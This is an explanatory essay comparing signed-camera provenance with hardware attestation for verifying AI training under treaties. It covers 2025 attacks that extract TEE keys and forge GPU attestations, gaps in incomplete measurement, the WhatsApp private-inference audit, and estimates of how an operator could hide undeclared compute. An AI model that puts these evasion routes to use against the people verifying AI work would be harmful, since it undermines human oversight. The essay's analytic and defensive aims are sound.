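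Devices with separate keys can still share another secret. Secret Network, a blockchain that hides its users' transactions, runs on computers with TEEs. A new computer must present an attestation to join, and then receives the master key that protects the private transactions. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how vulnerabilities published in August 2022 put this key at risk. A leak would have exposed every private transaction since the network began. The network froze new registrations that October. Designers of on-chip mechanisms could make the same mistake, for example by giving all the chips in a cluster one key for their logs.

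### Three attacks on server processors in 2025

An AI server's attestation depends partly on the TEE in its central processor. Intel makes two kinds of TEE. SGX isolates a single application, and TDX isolates a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer). AMD's SEV-SNP also isolates virtual machines. In autumn 2025, academic researchers announced three attacks on these products, all requiring physical access to the server.

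| Attack | Products affected | Published cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Access to protected data |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A signing key, and forged attestations that passed Intel's check |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys, and false attestations for Nvidia's GPUs |

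Earlier academic work had put the cost of comparable equipment at about $170,000. The WireTap attack takes less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says that maintenance staff in a data centre could carry out that attack without leaving a trace.

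Security updates did not prevent TEE.fail. The Georgia Tech and Purdue University researchers who discovered it wrote on their website that they had in some cases extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). According to the review, they forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's verification still gave it the highest grade, "UpToDate".

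The consequence for Nvidia matters most for AI governance. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* quotes the researchers' explanation that Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the central processor. The researchers could therefore use keys from Intel's or AMD's processors to run AI workloads with no TEE protection while the GPU's attestation still appeared valid. A strong key in the GPU doesn't help if the verifier learns about the GPU through a processor whose key the operator has. The operator could tell a regulator that a server was running approved software while training a different model on it.

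### What the makers will not defend against

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6 as affected, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations, the same answer it gave the KU Leuven group in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. The Ritual engineer adds that no update can repair the memory encryption, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

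AMD sometimes releases updates against attacks it considers out of scope. In December 2025 it did so for another attack that needs physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. It may have done so because firmware could fix this one.

Schneier, one of the designers of the 1996 authenticated camera, acknowledges in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that the attacks need physical access, but he rejects this as an excuse for the makers: "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." For governance he is plainly right, because the operator always has physical access. The makers have a better case where ordinary cloud customers are concerned. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at a Google data centre, and quotes a former Google engineer, Dionna Glaze, who thinks it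 was a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties. She sees the purpose of confidential computing as making it technically too expensive for anyone to compel a cloud company to disclose customers' data.

These defences all depend on the company running the building wanting to keep attackers out. Gloria Z writes that cameras and locked cages deter a rogue employee, but that key extraction is "relatively low-hanging fruit" under an international treaty.

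The responses in 2026 have mostly tried to tell the verifier who has the machine. In July, three Intel engineers published a draft standard for this, *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). It defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company. At present, an attestation from a server in a Google data centre can look exactly like one from a server in somebody's basement. The ownership statement would let a customer tell them apart, but would not make the key any harder to extract.

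A regulator would gain less, because the named owner is the company whose reports are in doubt. The statements could still help to build a register of machines. If a company had to sign for every machine it owned, any later reports from an unlisted machine would attract attention.

Blockchain networks changed their admission rules sooner. WireTap's discoverers had used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network and receive its master key. They recommended that such networks stop letting just anyone run a trusted machine. The Ritual engineer found that every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either added restrictions on who may run a machine or already had them. People with money at stake thus stopped treating a valid attestation as sufficient when they did not know who had the hardware.

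*Breaking the Root of Trust*, Intel's more favorable review of vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, says that outside researchers have found no breaks of confidential computing's isolation or cryptographic boundaries on Intel's latest platforms. But Intel's TEE.fail notice includes the Xeon 6. The two statements are consistent only if Intel leaves out attacks it considers out of scope or no longer counts the Xeon 6 among its latest platforms. A regulator reading a maker's security record would need to know which attacks the maker counts.

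### One photograph or thousands of chips

A forger needs to compromise only one camera to make a photo that can start a riot or ruin a reputation. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so if each has its own key, an operator who wants to hide the run has to compromise many of them. This appears to give defenders of AI chips a large advantage over defenders of cameras.

The published costs reduce it a good deal. The operator in the earlier example, who declared 4,000 chips as inference chips and used them for training, would have 500 servers, since AI servers commonly hold eight GPUs. At TEE.fail's 15 minutes per server, extracting all the keys would take one technician 125 hours, or about three working weeks. The equipment is reusable, but even if he bought a new $1,000 set for each server, he would spend $500,000. At a cautious $20,000 per chip, the 4,000 chips cost $80 million,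 so the equipment would add about 0.6% to that cost.

This calculation leaves out the researchers' specialist expertise, and they recorded their times in a laboratory. But a company that can build a frontier model can hire such specialists, and a government certainly can. A stronger objection is that the 2025 researchers took their keys from central processors. A mechanism that relied only on a key inside the GPU would require a different attack, and we can't infer its cost from their results.

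The number of chips also depends on the limit the regulator wants to enforce. Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, that diverts 1% of its capacity from declared work. The 100 diverted GPUs do 10¹⁷ operations per second. After 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days, they reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She uses the example to show how little undeclared work a verifier can safely miss, but it also applies to key extraction. A hundred GPUs fit in 13 servers, and at 15 minutes per server the technician would finish in just over three hours.

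The high price of the chips protects them only if a failed attack destroys them. In the published attacks the server keeps working, so the attacker risks very little. Suppose instead that an enclosure destroys the chip in a fraction q of attempts. For every chip he compromises, the attacker then loses on average

q / (1 − q)

others. At q = 50% he loses one chip for each success, which doubles the number he has to buy. At 90% he loses nine. A tamper response that works only half the time would thus cost this operator another $80 million, 160 times as much as the equipment. This is a strong argument for the sealed enclosures in the flexHEG proposals, though it assumes that each attempt is an independent gamble. An attacker who learns from his failures will lower q, and he can practise on a few chips before he touches the rest.

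A long training run helps the verifier in another way. A fake photo has to deceive its audience once, perhaps for a single news cycle, but an operator hiding a training run may have to keep his false reports consistent for months. A forged signature does not change a building's power consumption or network traffic. Gloria Z suggests unannounced challenges, such as giving a GPU a quick calculation that it can finish in time only if the declared model is already in its memory. The operator would have to pass these checks as well as forge his reports. More people would also know about the deception, and any of them could talk. Seals and inspections could add evidence that someone had opened a server, which matters because the attacks themselves may leave none.

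### The maker's root key

An attacker who obtains the maker's root key can create a key pair on a laptop and issue a certificate stating that it belongs to a genuine camera or chip, without opening any device. Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify hardware keys could, in principle, produce valid reports about any software without possessing a chip. Giving each device its own key doesn't prevent this, because the false certificate describes a device that doesn't exist.

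The maker might also have kept copies of real devices' keys. The Ritual engineer believes that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root key material of every processor they ship, because they need it to set up attestation, but calls this speculation. The engineer also fears that the American government could obtain such keys with a national security letter, a demand for records that the recipient may not disclose. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. It is doubtful that a letter meant for customer records could force a company to hand over a signing key, but a foreign government would hardly rest its security on that legal question. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on makers based in one country.

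AI governance has one advantage over photography. A picture desk receives photos from cameras it has never encountered, so it has to trust any key the root certifies. A regulator could record each AI chip's public key on delivery and then accept only reports signed by the listed chips, which would make a false certificate issued later useless. The list would not help against a maker who had kept a copy of a listed chip's private key or helped put false entries on the list.

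To rule out copies, a chip could derive its key from tiny random differences in its own silicon instead of receiving one in the factory. The circuit that does this is called a physically unclonable function. It regenerates the key when needed instead of storing it, and probing it tends to destroy the differences. The Trustless TEE Initiative, which wants hardware that doesn't require trust in Intel, AMD or cloud companies, has a four-year programme for a signing device of this kind. Its full next-generation TEE still needs a feasibility study. Gloria Z also mentions the less ambitious remedy of requiring keys from several parties, much as Simmons proposed for treaty instruments in 1988.

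Open designs address the secrecy of the hardware by letting anyone examine them for mistakes and see how the circuit handles its keys. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for a root of trust, the small circuit that protects a chip's first secrets and checks the first code it loads. Some commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain open designs. Gloria Z expects their use to spread, because parties that distrust each other have tended to share security-critical components, as they did with cryptographic procedures and operating-system kernels.

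Even with a published design, the buyer can't be sure that the factory followed it. Gloria Z describes manufacturing and the supply chain as "still quite opaque", although she thinks open designs would help a lot if inspectors could also verify the finished chips. Researchers are working on ways to inspect a chip without destroying it. An open root of trust alone would not have stopped TEE.fail, which exploited the way the processor protects its external memory. The maker would still have to change that part or enclose it, and somebody would still have to hold the key at the top of the certificate chain.

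## When the device signs something it should have refused

A forger does not need a camera's key if he can get the camera to sign his picture. The key stays in the secure enclave and the certificate is genuine, so the verifier's checks all succeed even though the camera never took the picture. Nikon's first C2PA camera failed this way a week after Nikon introduced the feature.

### A camera that signed pictures it had not taken

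Nikon (2025) released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III on 27 August 2025. This was the camera's first major update, and it added signing along with bird detection, automatic shooting, a webcam function and several smaller changes. On 3 September the photographer Adam Horshack, posting as snapsy (2025), reported in *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* that the camera could "apply C2PA credentials for photos it didn't take". Its multiple-exposure mode could build on an existing image file without checking where the file came from, and the camera signed the result as its own.

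Horshack used two ordinary Z6IIIs and did not break the cryptography. He called the feature a "soft target", according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*. Within three weeks he had a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated image, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), so he had not photographed a screen. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, suspended the service and revoked the certificates.

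Nikon had given some thought to what the camera should not sign. Its announcement mentions restrictions on shooting while signing is on, and the camera adds no provenance record to pictures edited in the camera. Multiple exposure can also rework existing material, but it counts as a way of shooting, which may be why Nikon overlooked it.

### Every path to the signature

Starling Lab's condition that a processor sign only data arriving by a predefined path covers many paths in a modern camera, because any feature that affects the picture can add another path from the sensor to the signature. Features can also be combined. Firmware 2.00 let photographers use pixel shift, which records several slightly displaced frames, together with focus shift or exposure bracketing. A camera with n such features has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to test, so 20 features make 190 pairs, and a 21st adds 20 more.

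Horshack suggested that the Z6III should not sign multiple exposures at all, and PetaPixel suggested that the mode should reject unsigned images. Either change would fix this one feature. A safer design would sign a picture only if it came by a path that the maker had explicitly approved. If the maker then forgot about a feature, its pictures would go unsigned, which would annoy photographers but not help a forger. Another bug that Horshack found in the same firmware erred on the side of not signing. The camera read the certificate's start time as local time when it was given in Greenwich time, so a photographer in New York would have had to wait an extra four hours before the camera began to sign.

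Apple's Reference Image mode, in which the sensor itself signs the raw pixels, goes furthest in this direction. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), the phone restarts the sensor in a dedicated mode, and Apple prevents even the sensor's firmware from changing the pixels. Zoom and lens data come from outside the sensor, so the phone's secure enclave signs them separately, and these data cannot alter the picture. The tradeoff is that the mode works only with the main camera, and the verifier has to ask what software Apple's servers run when they develop the picture.

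### What an attestation can leave out

For an AI server, the corresponding failure is incomplete measurement. The behaviour of a program depends on its settings as well as its code, but the measurement may cover only the code:

behaviour = f(code, settings)

measurement = H(code)

Suppose a regulator requires a program that logs every training job, and the program has a setting that turns the log off. If the chip's measurement, a hash of the code, omits that setting, the chip signs the same measurement whether the log is on or off. The regulator then cannot tell whether the log exists, even though the chip has kept its key secret and hashed the code correctly.

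Gloria Z lists environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program), switches for optional features and a program's startup arguments as things a measurement can miss. She considers gaps of this kind "perhaps the most likely failure mode" of a measurement. A measurement could also fail to distinguish between two models. If a hashing scheme ignored the order of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it would give the models (2, 5) and (5, 2) the same hash even though nobody had broken the hash function.

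Even a complete measurement at launch may not match what the machine is running an hour later. A program can be present without ever running, and an attacker who takes over the operating system can replace files after the measurement. Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI inference, includes a settings file in the measurement and has a small program enforce it before anything else starts. This makes the measurement a better guide to what runs, but it still relies on the operating system not being compromised afterwards.

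An attestation may also cover only part of a server. Gloria Z points out that an operator could run a second virtual machine next to the one the auditor has verified, and the verified machine's attestation would not show it. The auditor therefore needs a separate account of what the rest of the hardware is doing.

### The audit of WhatsApp's private AI

WhatsApp offers AI summaries of private messages that its owner, Meta, is not supposed to be able to read. The language model runs in TEEs on servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA H100s, and the user's phone checks an attestation before it sends any messages. Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the review, which took six consultants a total of 12 working weeks in February 2025. The consultants had full access to the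 source code and assumed that an attacker might be a Meta insider with physical access to the servers, which is close to the situation of a regulator who suspects the operator.

Trail of Bits found 28 issues when it audited WhatsApp's Private Inference, and rated eight as high severity. Two of the 28 were cases of incomplete measurement. The servers loaded some settings after the measurement was taken, and the measurement left out tables that describe the hardware to the operating system. According to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), an insider could have exploited the first gap to run malicious code inside the TEE and the second to read its protected memory, and the attestation would still have passed in both cases.

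Other findings concerned the phone's side of the check. The attestation contained no nonce from the phone, so an attacker who had once compromised a server could have reused its old report indefinitely. The phone also accepted the security patch level that the server's firmware reported, when it should have checked the level against AMD's signed certificate.

Meta now strictly restricts the settings, includes the hardware tables in the measurement and ties each attestation to one connection. Before launch, it fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four, and these 20 included all eight high-severity issues. It did not fix eight minor issues and explained why.

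During the review, the consultants did not attempt physical attacks or examine AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. They found that the servers running the language models did not verify the GPUs' attestations, and they recommended another review once Meta had finished implementing that verification. The October 2026 revision of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a check at startup that shuts down the virtual machine if the GPU's attestation fails.

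Trail of Bits concludes that the faults were in the implementation rather than in TEEs themselves, and expects other companies to repeat them. It advises companies to hire security reviewers early, and it has a financial interest in that advice because it sells security reviews. But its findings are specific, and Meta changed the system in response.

Meta wanted this system to pass. Operators who planned to evade a regulator would have little reason to look for gaps in the measurement and would keep quiet about any they found. A regulator therefore could not rely on operators to commission their own audits and report all the findings.

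### Weekly releases and small images

Camera firmware changes slowly. The Z6III had been on sale for about a year when it received its first major update (PetaPixel, *Nikon Z6 III’s First Major Firmware Update Adds Bird AF, Auto Capture*, 2025). An earlier version fixed just two faults, one with certain memory cards and one with network connections (Hogan, *Nikon Z6 III Firmware Update*). Meta, by contrast, releases a new base image (the complete package of software that a virtual machine loads) for its private AI servers every week. It also logs twelve kinds of component separately, including the model, its prompts and the applications.

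Auditors cannot repeat a full audit at that pace. A second firm, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days auditing the WhatsApp system, according to CyberInsider. It listed 21 vulnerabilities, and heise online's *Writing Help* puts the two firms' total at 49, though some may overlap. Trail of Bits spent about 65 person-days, including five days checking Meta's fixes, so the two audits together took about 180. Repeating both for every weekly release would occupy about 36 people full-time.

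Reviewers would have to concentrate on what had changed, and Meta's separate logging helps them do so. This focus saves a great deal of work but can miss the kind of fault Nikon had. Multiple exposure was not among the new features Nikon announced, and it caused no problem in a camera that did not sign images. A reviewer who read only the new signing code could have found no fault in it.

A regulator could not simply freeze the software either. Gloria Z argues that once a firmware vulnerability is known and patched, verifiers should immediately treat older versions as insecure. If the regulator insists on an audit before every update, servers will keep running software with known vulnerabilities while the auditors work. If it lets urgent updates through first, it has to trust the operator for a few days or weeks. The second choice seems better for security patches, provided an audit follows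 and the operator cannot label every update urgent.

The regulator has an advantage over camera makers because it can require a small software image. Photographers buy cameras for features such as bird detection, and a maker that removed them to protect the signature would lose customers. A server that runs one AI service needs far less software. Gloria Z describes an image with only the core of the operating system, a program that starts everything and the application itself. It would have no remote login, no tool for installing software and no Bluetooth driver. Meta has done much of this by removing all non-essential services from its base image, including the ordinary network interfaces. The only extra modules it loads into the operating system's core are GPU drivers.

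The remaining software is still large, because it includes a version of Linux, the drivers and the programs that run the model. Training would also be harder to cover than the WhatsApp service, because developers change their training code as they experiment. It might be more practical to keep the monitoring software small and fixed, and put it where the training code cannot interfere with it. The flexHEG proposals do this with a separate guarantee processor.

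### Reproducible builds, public logs and outside testing

A verifier who receives a measurement needs to know which software it stands for. A build process turns human-readable source code into the file that the machine runs. In a reproducible build, anyone who starts from the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. The verifier can then read the source code, build the file and compare its measurement with the one the chip signed.

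Few builds are reproducible today, because small details often differ from one machine to the next. Developers can instead have an outside service build the file and sign a record of how it did so, but then the inspector has to trust the service. Outsiders could not reproduce WhatsApp's images from public sources in 2025, and Trail of Bits wrote in April 2026 that full reproducibility was still a challenge. Reproducible builds also would not have closed the gap in WhatsApp's settings, because even if an inspector had built an identical file, the server would still have loaded the unmeasured settings afterwards.

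Public logs make it harder for an operator to give different software to different people. Meta submits the hash of each component to a log that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, maintains and signs. The phone will not connect to a server whose software is not in the log, so Meta could not secretly direct one user's phone to a server running a special version. Apple made a similar promise for the private cloud that now develops Reference Images, and also promised to publish every software image in use (quoted by 9to5Mac).

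Meta concedes in a footnote that its log is simple. More elaborate logs link their entries with hashes so that outsiders can detect a deletion or a change. Meta's users have to trust Cloudflare instead, and the Trail of Bits consultants listed this dependence on one honest party among their findings. Meta may also delay the release of an image that contains a confidential security fix, typically by up to 90 days. At one release a week, it could issue about a dozen newer images in that time. Hess and colleagues recommend that in such cases an outside reviewer examine the changes at once and publish the result.

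The most awkward gap for AI governance is that Meta keeps its models and their instructions private and logs only their hashes. A regulator could tell from the log that a model had changed, but not what the new model could do.

Testing before launch could have caught some of these faults in both cameras and servers. *Content Inauthentication*, an article on Hogan's website about Nikon cameras, blames the Z6III's flaw on a lack of proper external testing. Trail of Bits thinks many of WhatsApp's faults would have shown up in negative testing, in which testers feed a system bad inputs and check that it refuses them. For Nikon, this would have meant trying each shooting mode with a picture the camera had not taken.

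Anyone can buy a Z6III, and a photographer outside Nikon found its flaw in a week, but far fewer people can experiment on a data centre's servers. Hess and colleagues therefore recommend that Meta publish tools that let researchers run its images on rented cloud machines and compare the resulting measurements with the log.

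## Photographing a screen, and its counterpart in computing

A signing camera pointed at a computer screen produces a validly signed photo of whatever the screen shows. Unlike Nikon's camera, this one has no fault, since it signs an accurate record of the light from the screen. Viewers are mistaken when they take the signature as proof that the scene itself took place. A device can sign only what reaches its sensor, a gap that security researchers call the analog hole.

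Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories described the problem for surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* (2014). They wrote that signing "begins at the camera" and does not address "before the lens" tampering. If someone puts a still photograph of the room in front of the lens, the camera keeps signing pictures of an undisturbed room. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025), which favours signing inside the device, calls photographing a generated picture "a potential major flaw" of the approach. People can exploit the same flaw with prints, projections and sound recordings.

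The published defences gather more evidence about what was in front of the lens. A stronger key or a better secure enclave would not help, because neither the key nor the enclave has failed.

### Depth recorded with the picture

A screen is flat, while most newsworthy scenes have a foreground and a background. Sony therefore has its cameras record depth, the distance to each part of the scene, and add it to the file with the signature. The camera captures the picture and the depth data along the same line of sight, so both describe the same subject. A news organisation uploads the file to Sony's validation site, which reports whether the subject was three-dimensional. Sony extended its authenticity checks to video in October 2025, and PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025) shows the case Sony had in mind, in which one person photographs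 a speaker on a stage and another photographs a speaker on a screen.

Only paying subscribers can run the depth check. A reader with free C2PA software sees a valid signature on both the photo of the stage and the photo of the screen, and can learn the result of the depth check only if the news organisation publishes Sony's report. Sony notes that some of its cameras do not support the check.

Sony claims "a high degree of accuracy" but gives no error rate. Geometry suggests where the errors would be. Suppose a camera estimates depth by comparing two views from points a distance B apart. With focal length f, an object at distance Z shifts by fB/Z between the views, so a small error e in measuring the shift causes a depth error of about

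Z² × e / (fB)

The error grows with the square of the distance. A camera that is accurate to 5 centimetres at 2 metres would be off by about 5 metres at 20 metres. Its depth measurements could easily distinguish a face from a portrait on a monitor, but would show little depth in a fire on the far side of a valley. A genuine photo of a poster or a leaked document would also look flat. Measured depth is therefore good evidence that a photo does not show a screen, but missing depth is only weak evidence that it does. Laser or infrared sensors, which *On-Device Watermarking* also suggests, measure distance differently but have limited range too.

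### Software that looks for screens

Photographing a screen usually leaves traces in the image. The screen's pixel grid interferes with the sensor's grid and produces wavy bands called moiré. Edges also become softer, and the screen's refresh can add noise. Researchers train neural networks to recognise these traces.

Sood, Natgunanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating S-RAHA*, built such a detector for dating and messaging apps, where people get around a block on screenshots by photographing the phone with another phone. They collected 1,500 original photos and 1,500 photos of screens and set aside 450 for the final test. The detector wrongly flagged 1.78% of the originals and missed 0.89% of the rephotographed pictures. (These rates correspond to four and two errors, which would make the accuracy 98.67%, slightly below the 98.89% that the paper gives.)

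These are good results, but even a small rate of false alarms is a burden when forgeries are rare. Suppose a picture desk receives 10,000 signed photos and ten of them are photos of screens. At the published rates, the detector would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 178 genuine photos, so only about one flagged photo in 19 would be a forgery. The false alarms came mainly from photos with strong motion blur, photos taken through glass and heavily compressed files, all of which are common in news work. Sood and colleagues have not validated the detector for professional cameras or prints. Its misses involved high-end OLED screens, and the traces it detects become fainter as displays improve.

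A harder test uses devices and subjects that were not in the training data. In *Receipt Replay OOD*, Vinogradov (2026) trained three detectors on pictures of identity documents, then tested them on 497 photos of real shop receipts and 804 photos of receipts on screens, made with three phones and two laptops. The metric was the area under the ROC curve (AUC). An AUC of 100 means the detector always gives a screen photo a higher suspicion score than a genuine one, and 50 is no better than chance.

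| Detector | AUC on familiar material | AUC on receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 89.5 | 47.75 |
| EfficientNet, first trained on general photos | 88.45 | 65.32 |
| Vision transformer with a general-purpose image model inside | 87.12 | 82.17 |

On familiar material the three detectors scored nearly the same, but the one that scored highest did slightly worse than chance on the receipts. It had apparently learned peculiarities of its training pictures instead of the traces of screens. Even the best detector would rate a random genuine photo as more suspect than a random screen photo about 18% of the time. Vinogradov used a small collection of mostly black-and-white receipts, so his figures don't predict performance on news photos, but they are a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure from a developer's own collection. For now, an editor could use such software to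 choose which pictures to examine more closely, but not to accept or reject them.

### Cameras and lights that check the scene

A forger who puts a photograph in front of one camera may still appear in the view of another. Baldwin and colleagues suggest installing several cameras so that each has another in its field of view. They did not measure how well this works, and someone must choose the positions in advance. At a public event, independent photographers provide a similar check without planning to, since a forger would have to explain why nobody else's pictures show what his shows.

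The Sandia engineers mainly proposed changing the scene unpredictably and checking that the change shows up in the picture. They were working on a camera that sits outside a radioactive room and receives its image through a pipe several metres long, which gives a cheat more places to insert a false picture. Their system projects spots of light onto the scene through much the same path, in the opposite direction. A trusted random source varies the spots' colour, brightness, number, size and position from frame to frame, and software compares the frames pixel by pixel. The spots can be too faint for people to notice.

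This is the optical version of the nonce that a verifier sends to a chip. Suppose each frame has five equally likely settings, one for each of four colours and one for no light. A video recorded beforehand would match ten frames in a row with probability

(1/5)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 9.8 million

Baldwin and colleagues built a mock-up with LEDs of four wavelengths and about 2 metres between the front mirrors and the camera. A blue spot was clearly visible on a toolbox in a brightly lit room. They had not yet automated detecting the spots, so they had no error rates. They also considered putting a clock in the scene but thought this had limited value because the clock's owner can set it to any time.

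Recent systems hide a signal in an event's lighting so that every camera present records it. Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, make lamps flicker in a secret pattern that looks like ordinary noise. Someone who knows the pattern can use any video of the event to recover an image of the scene as the coded lamp alone would light it. Objects that a forger adds later do not reflect the coded light, and a cut causes a jump in the pattern. *Towards Imperceptible Watermarking Via Environment Illumination for Consumer Cameras* (2025) describes lamps that vary their colour spectrum instead. They can hide up to 128 bits in a ten-second clip, enough to reveal that a video was not filmed in the claimed place.

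In *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures (Extended Version)* (2025), Schwartz, Yan and colleagues object that a forger could copy the flicker from a real video onto a fake, because the pattern does not depend on what happens in the scene. In their system, VeriLight, a device next to the speaker films the speech, condenses the speaker's identity and facial movements into 150 bits, and projects them with an authentication code as invisible light. Software can later compare those bits with the face in a published video. VeriLight detected all the falsified videos in the main tests, with an AUC of at least 99. When a forger had changed as little as 1.35 seconds, the AUC was at least 90. The system works at distances up to 3 metres and angles up to 60 degrees, which would leave out much of the audience at a large rally.

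These are the best published results against false scenes, but they require equipment installed at the scene beforehand. A speaker can install it at her own press conference, and an inspector can install it in a storage hall, but a photographer at a flood or an air strike has no such opportunity. The authenticity of those pictures is often what matters most.

### What a chip can and cannot observe

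A data centre is a fixed site that a regulator could equip in advance. An AI chip also has an advantage over a camera, because it counts operations that its own circuits carry out rather than recording something outside itself. An operator therefore can't stage a computation for it to count. He may tamper with the counter or extract the key, but if the chip is intact, its count is right. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect on-chip methods eventually to have the smallest margins of error for this reason. Power meters and other outside instruments can only be used to infer what a chip is doing.

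A chip cannot detect what its work is for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For models that existed before the agreement, it bans further training above 10²³. A run of 5 × 10²³ operations would therefore fall below the ban if it started from scratch, but would break the treaty if it continued training an old model. The chip does the same kind of arithmetic in both cases. It could sign a hash of the numbers that the run started from, and a regulator could compare that hash with the hashes of old models, but changing a single number in an old model would change its hash, so the two would no longer match.

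A chip also can't detect whether its job is part of a larger one. The draft treaty has a lower limit, the Monitored Threshold, at 10²² operations, which 16 H100s would reach in about a week. Just over a hundred runs below that limit add up to 10²⁴. If each run continues training the model from the previous one, together they are one prohibited run, even though every signed total is correct. Petrie and Aarne would address this by attaching logs to data that carry the earlier totals forward, which works only if every chip in the series keeps such a log.

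The data that reaches a chip is the closest counterpart to the light that reaches a camera. A chip can sign an accurate hash of the file it received, but the file may contain results from a machine that the operator never declared. Similarly, an operator could run a required safety test on a harmless model and present the valid report as if it were about a different model. The verifier needs a record that links the tested model to the one in use, just as an editor needs evidence that links a signed photo to its caption.

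### "This is genuine" and "nothing else ran"

A photographer who submits a signed picture makes a claim about one file. The editor can check the claim without knowing how many other pictures the photographer took or how many cameras he owns. A government that joins a treaty on AI training claims that none of its computers did a prohibited run. Ten thousand genuine reports do not prove this, because one unreported run would make it false.

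Gloria Z divides the verifier's task into accuracy, policy-adherence and completeness. A declaration is accurate if the chips did the work it describes, and it adheres to policy if that work was allowed. The declarations are complete if they leave out no more than a small, known amount of computation. Workload attestation helps mainly with accuracy and policy-adherence. She lists completeness and trust in the makers of the keys among the problems with "no settled design". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements.

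A verifier can at least reduce the negative claim to a finite number of hours to check. Ten thousand chips have 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the operator has to assign each of those hours to a declared job, to maintenance or to idle time, an omission leaves a gap in the accounts. The verifier can then pick hours at random and ask for evidence, such as recomputation, in which trusted chips rerun part of a declared job to see whether the result is roughly the same. Sampling only from a list of declared jobs could reveal false entries but not missing ones.

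Photography has no such total, since nobody knows how many pictures could have been taken of an event. Baker and colleagues chose to account for computation because the alternatives are harder to track. Electricity has many other uses, and stored data and algorithms take up very little space.

### One per cent of a data centre

The accounts have to be very precise. In Gloria Z's example, a 10,000-GPU data centre uses 1% of its capacity for undeclared work. At her assumed 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, that 1% does 10¹⁷ operations per second and reaches the draft treaty's limit in roughly 100 days. At 4 × 10¹⁴, a more realistic average for a long training run, it would take about 289 days. Either way, the operator could reach the limit within a year while accounting honestly for 99% of the capacity.

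The same calculation gives the largest share of capacity that a verifier can safely leave unexplained. For N chips that each do r operations per second over a time T, and a limit of C operations, the share is

C / (N × r × T)

If a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the limit is 10²⁴ operations, the verifier could leave at most 0.32% of a year's computation unexplained. With 100,000 chips, the share falls to 0.032%, and 1% of the data centre's capacity would reach the limit in less than 12 days. Under a limit of 10²⁵, the figure in the EU AI Act, the share for the smaller data centre would be 3.2%. A treaty with a low limit therefore requires much more accurate instruments, and the accuracy required increases as data centres grow.

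Meeting it with instruments outside the chips would be hard. Baker and colleagues describe several signs of hidden work: the declared jobs seem unnecessarily slow, the chips draw more power than those jobs need, or the detailed pattern of power use looks wrong. To use the first sign, a verifier has to know how fast a declared job could have run. Large training jobs reach perhaps 40% of a chip's theoretical speed. For 10,000 chips, each with a theoretical speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the difference between 40% and 39% is 10¹⁷ operations per second, the amount in the example. Two honest engineers could easily disagree by one percentage point about how efficient a new training program ought to be. The same problem arises with power readings if the combined error in the meters and the model of the job's power use is more than 1%.

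Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to thousands of chips running for several months, partly because sampling and approximate measurements may not distinguish small violations from noise. Two thousand chips running for three months at 10¹⁵ operations per second each do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or 16 times the draft treaty's ban threshold. The hundred GPUs in the example are far below that scale. According to the RAND paper, analog sensors and whistleblower programmes would probably be unreliable for detecting small-scale use, because the work would fall within the sensors' margin of error and few employees would have to know about it. The paper describes on-chip methods and devices that record the traffic between chips as more promising, because they observe code and data directly.

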